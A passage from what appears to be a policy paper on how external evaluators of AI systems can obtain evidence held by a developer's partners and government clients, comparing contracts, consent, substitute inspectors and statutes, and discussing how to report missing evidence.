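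| Solution | What E sees | Who can still refuse | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's contract with A names evaluators in advance | 7 items, or 9 if E may also inspect B | B, before it signs; C, at any time | E's findings, and the gaps if the contract lets E describe them |
| A asks for consent case by case | 5 to 8 items, all from A's files | B and C, each time | E's findings, but perhaps nothing about refusals |
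| A substitute whom B and C trust inspects their material | 5 items, plus the substitute's account of the other 7 | B and C, by rejecting the substitute or limiting the task | E's findings, and the parts of the substitute's report that B and C clear |
| A statute gives E access | 7 items, or 9 if the law also requires inspection clauses | C, under secrecy law | Whatever the statute lets or requires E to publish |
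| A separate evaluator reviews each partner | 5 items, plus whatever the other evaluators may tell E | B and C, by refusing their own reviews | Up to three reports, which may not fit together |

A confidentiality agreement that names evaluators gives them access to the same items as a statute would. The statute is more dependable because it applies even if one developer doesn't want to ask for the clause or the other doesn't want to sign it. But developers could sign a contract much sooner, and lawmakers could later copy terms that had worked.

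A substitute inspector would work best for C's material. C could admit a former official with a clearance, who would read the logs and tell E how often the adapted model had answered dangerous requests. Germany's experience with Kurt Graulich, who inspected the NSA's search terms for a Bundestag committee, suggests two precautions. E should write the questions and also help choose the inspector. The agreement should also state that accepting a summary does not weaken E's later claim to the original logs, because the German court counted Graulich's report among the reasons to withhold the lists of search terms.

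An AI program might be able to replace the human inspector. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive for a company to share directly. C could run such a program on its closed network and release the summary once an official had checked it. No outsider would need to read the logs, but E could not check the summary against the logs, and C could leave out the worst ones before running the program.

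Three separate evaluators could see all twelve items between them and all report favourably, even if nobody had compared the adapted model with the original. E might find that A's original model refuses nearly all dangerous requests, B's evaluator might find that B followed its own procedures, and C's evaluator might find few complaints from officials.

European overseers had this problem because the law did not let them exchange classified information. Evaluators of A and B could avoid it for commercial secrets if their contracts let them share information with each other. C's evaluator would still have to follow secrecy law.

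Separate reviews would also be expensive. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, asked for several evaluators with different specialities at each developer. This would bring more expertise to developer A's evidence but would not give A's evaluators access to developer B's.

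### Asking each partner separately

Case-by-case consent is the easiest solution to start with, because nobody has to rewrite a contract. It becomes less reliable as the number of partners grows. Suppose A has four partners, and each agrees to a request 80% of the time, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all four agree is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41, or about 41%

With ten partners, the chance falls to about 11%. For A to have an 80% chance of consent from all four, each would have to agree about 95% of the time.

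These numbers are illustrative, and real partners would not decide independently. If all four used the same standard contract and the same lawyers, they might nearly always give the same answer, and the chance of unanimous consent would approach 80%. E can also learn something without unanimous consent, since on average 3.2 of the four would agree.

The same arithmetic applies to delays. If each partner has an 80% chance of replying within a month, A has only a 41% chance of receiving all four replies by then. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 working days as long enough for most tests, so E might finish testing before the last partner replies.

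A more serious problem is that partners are more likely to refuse to release a document that makes them look bad. Suppose E asks for 100 documents, 20 of which reveal a fault. The partners release 72 of the 80 harmless documents but only 8 of the 20 that reveal a fault. They have agreed to 80% of the requests, but E finds faults in 8 of 80 documents, or 10%, although the true rate is 20%. Of the 20 documents that E did not see, 12 reveal a fault.

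A partner that gives consent in advance can't select documents in this way, because it does not yet know what they will contain.

### Terms for a contract

A could ask for the following terms in its contracts with partners and accept matching ones in its agreement with E:

1. A may show the partner's information about the system to any evaluator who meets an agreed standard, for a safety evaluation only. The evaluator must protect the information at least as well as A does.
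2. Any subcontractor that holds weights, data, safeguards or records for the system must accept the same terms. Anyone the evaluator hires must accept the same duty of secrecy.
3. A must keep an up-to-date register of its partners and what each one holds, and show it to the evaluator.
4. Anyone who withholds evidence must tell the evaluator within ten working days who objected and why.
5. The evaluator may publish what kinds of evidence it did not see and how the gaps affect its conclusions. Nobody may veto this statement.

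B could object that naming evaluators in advance means agreeing to recipients it has never met. For example, A might choose E two years later, just after some of E's staff had worked with B's closest rival. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Both would make it easier for B to accept an evaluator it doesn't know.

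Without such bodies, B could keep a right to object to a particular person with a conflict of interest. That right must be narrow, because if B can object for any reason, A is back to asking for consent case by case. B could also ask E to read the most sensitive files on site. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see such files, under a restrictive NDA.

The clause could also give E access to whatever A's own safety staff may see. In a letter whose signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the AI Evaluator Forum asked for evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspace as a company's internal assessors. The News International reports that the forum also asked for access to company boards, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation. Equal access would make little difference if B's contract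 let only A's employees read B's report. B therefore has to accept the rule too, and even then the rule would not give E access to B's servers.

The duty on subcontractors may be unrealistic for weaker companies. A small developer cannot dictate terms to a large cloud company, and a small data supplier may not have the staff to deal with evaluators. The EU's rules for banks address unequal bargaining power by requiring every bank to demand the same clause. Developers could also limit the duty to subcontractors with evidence about how the system behaves, which would exclude the data centre's builder and electricity supplier.

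Subcontractors on the evaluator's side create a different risk, because every additional recipient could leak confidential information. Brundage and colleagues still favour subcontracting and joint teams when no single organisation has all the necessary expertise. B could reasonably ask for the names of the people who will read its files.

A register of partnerships would help thieves as well as evaluators, since it would show which companies hold the adapted weights. The developer could reduce this risk by using codenames and letting evaluators read the register only at its offices. But a customer's contract may forbid the developer to reveal that the customer exists, in which case the developer would have to warn evaluators that the register might be incomplete. If every developer gave the same warning, it would not expose any customer, but evaluators would learn very little from it.

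The register could also go out of date. New Zealand's GCSB, for example, forgot about a foreign system in its own building. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. An evaluator working continuously could compare the register with the systems it encountered.

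Notices of refusal might encourage partners to write less down. If B knows that withholding a report will count against it, its engineers may describe a filter failure to A by phone. Refusals would fall, but E would learn less than before. E could partly guard against this by comparing the notices with the register. If B had run a busy filter for a year and never sent A an incident report, E would have good reason to interview B's engineers.

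E should pay more attention to a refusal from a company that normally shares everything than to one from a ministry that withholds all its logs, because the ministry's refusal reveals nothing about whether there is a problem. GovAI calls for clear escalation mechanisms, and E could take a serious dispute to A's board. The board cannot overrule B, but it can delay a release or decline to renew B's contract.

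### Reporting what is missing

Under its published approach to risk assessment, METR may tell readers whether a developer redacted information and whether any findings depended significantly on it, as it did in its November assessment of Anthropic.

This right covers evidence that the evaluator has seen but readers have not. Partners' secrets can create a different gap, because E may never see the evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues' review of Anthropic's section on misalignment is a better model for that case. It opens by stating that the review was fairly lightweight, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and did not have the deeper access Anthropic had since announced. A contract should protect E's right to report both kinds of gap.

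Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give each report one of four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper describes the first level as the peak of current practice and the top two as not yet feasible.

A standard scale would make it harder for A to present a review of its own files as a review of the whole system. But readers might not be able to tell from a single grade where evidence is missing. If E knew a lot about the original model and nothing about the adapted one, a middling grade would not accurately describe its knowledge of either. METR's practice of describing individual gaps would help readers more in this case, though it makes reports harder to compare.

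Brundage and colleagues also propose that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. If E's finding assumes that B uses a certain filter, it should lapse when B replaces the filter. The contract would have to require B to report such changes. Otherwise, E's finding could remain in force long after it stopped being true.

The best objection to a statement about gaps is that E cannot know how unseen evidence would change its conclusions. METR had read the evidence that Anthropic redacted, but E would have to guess what B's logs contain. A cautious evaluator might write that the missing evidence could change everything, and readers would soon ignore the warning.

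E can often be more precise by giving a range. Suppose A's own service handles 70% of all requests to a model, and E finds misuse in 1% of them. B's platform handles the other 30%, but E cannot see its logs. The overall rate of misuse must then be between 0.7%, if no requests through B are misuse, and 30.7%, if all of them are. The upper limit is absurd, but it shows how much the missing logs could matter. If E assumes that the rate at B is at most five times the rate at A, the upper limit falls to 2.2%. E can publish this assumption with the result, and B can show E the logs if it thinks the assumption is unfair.
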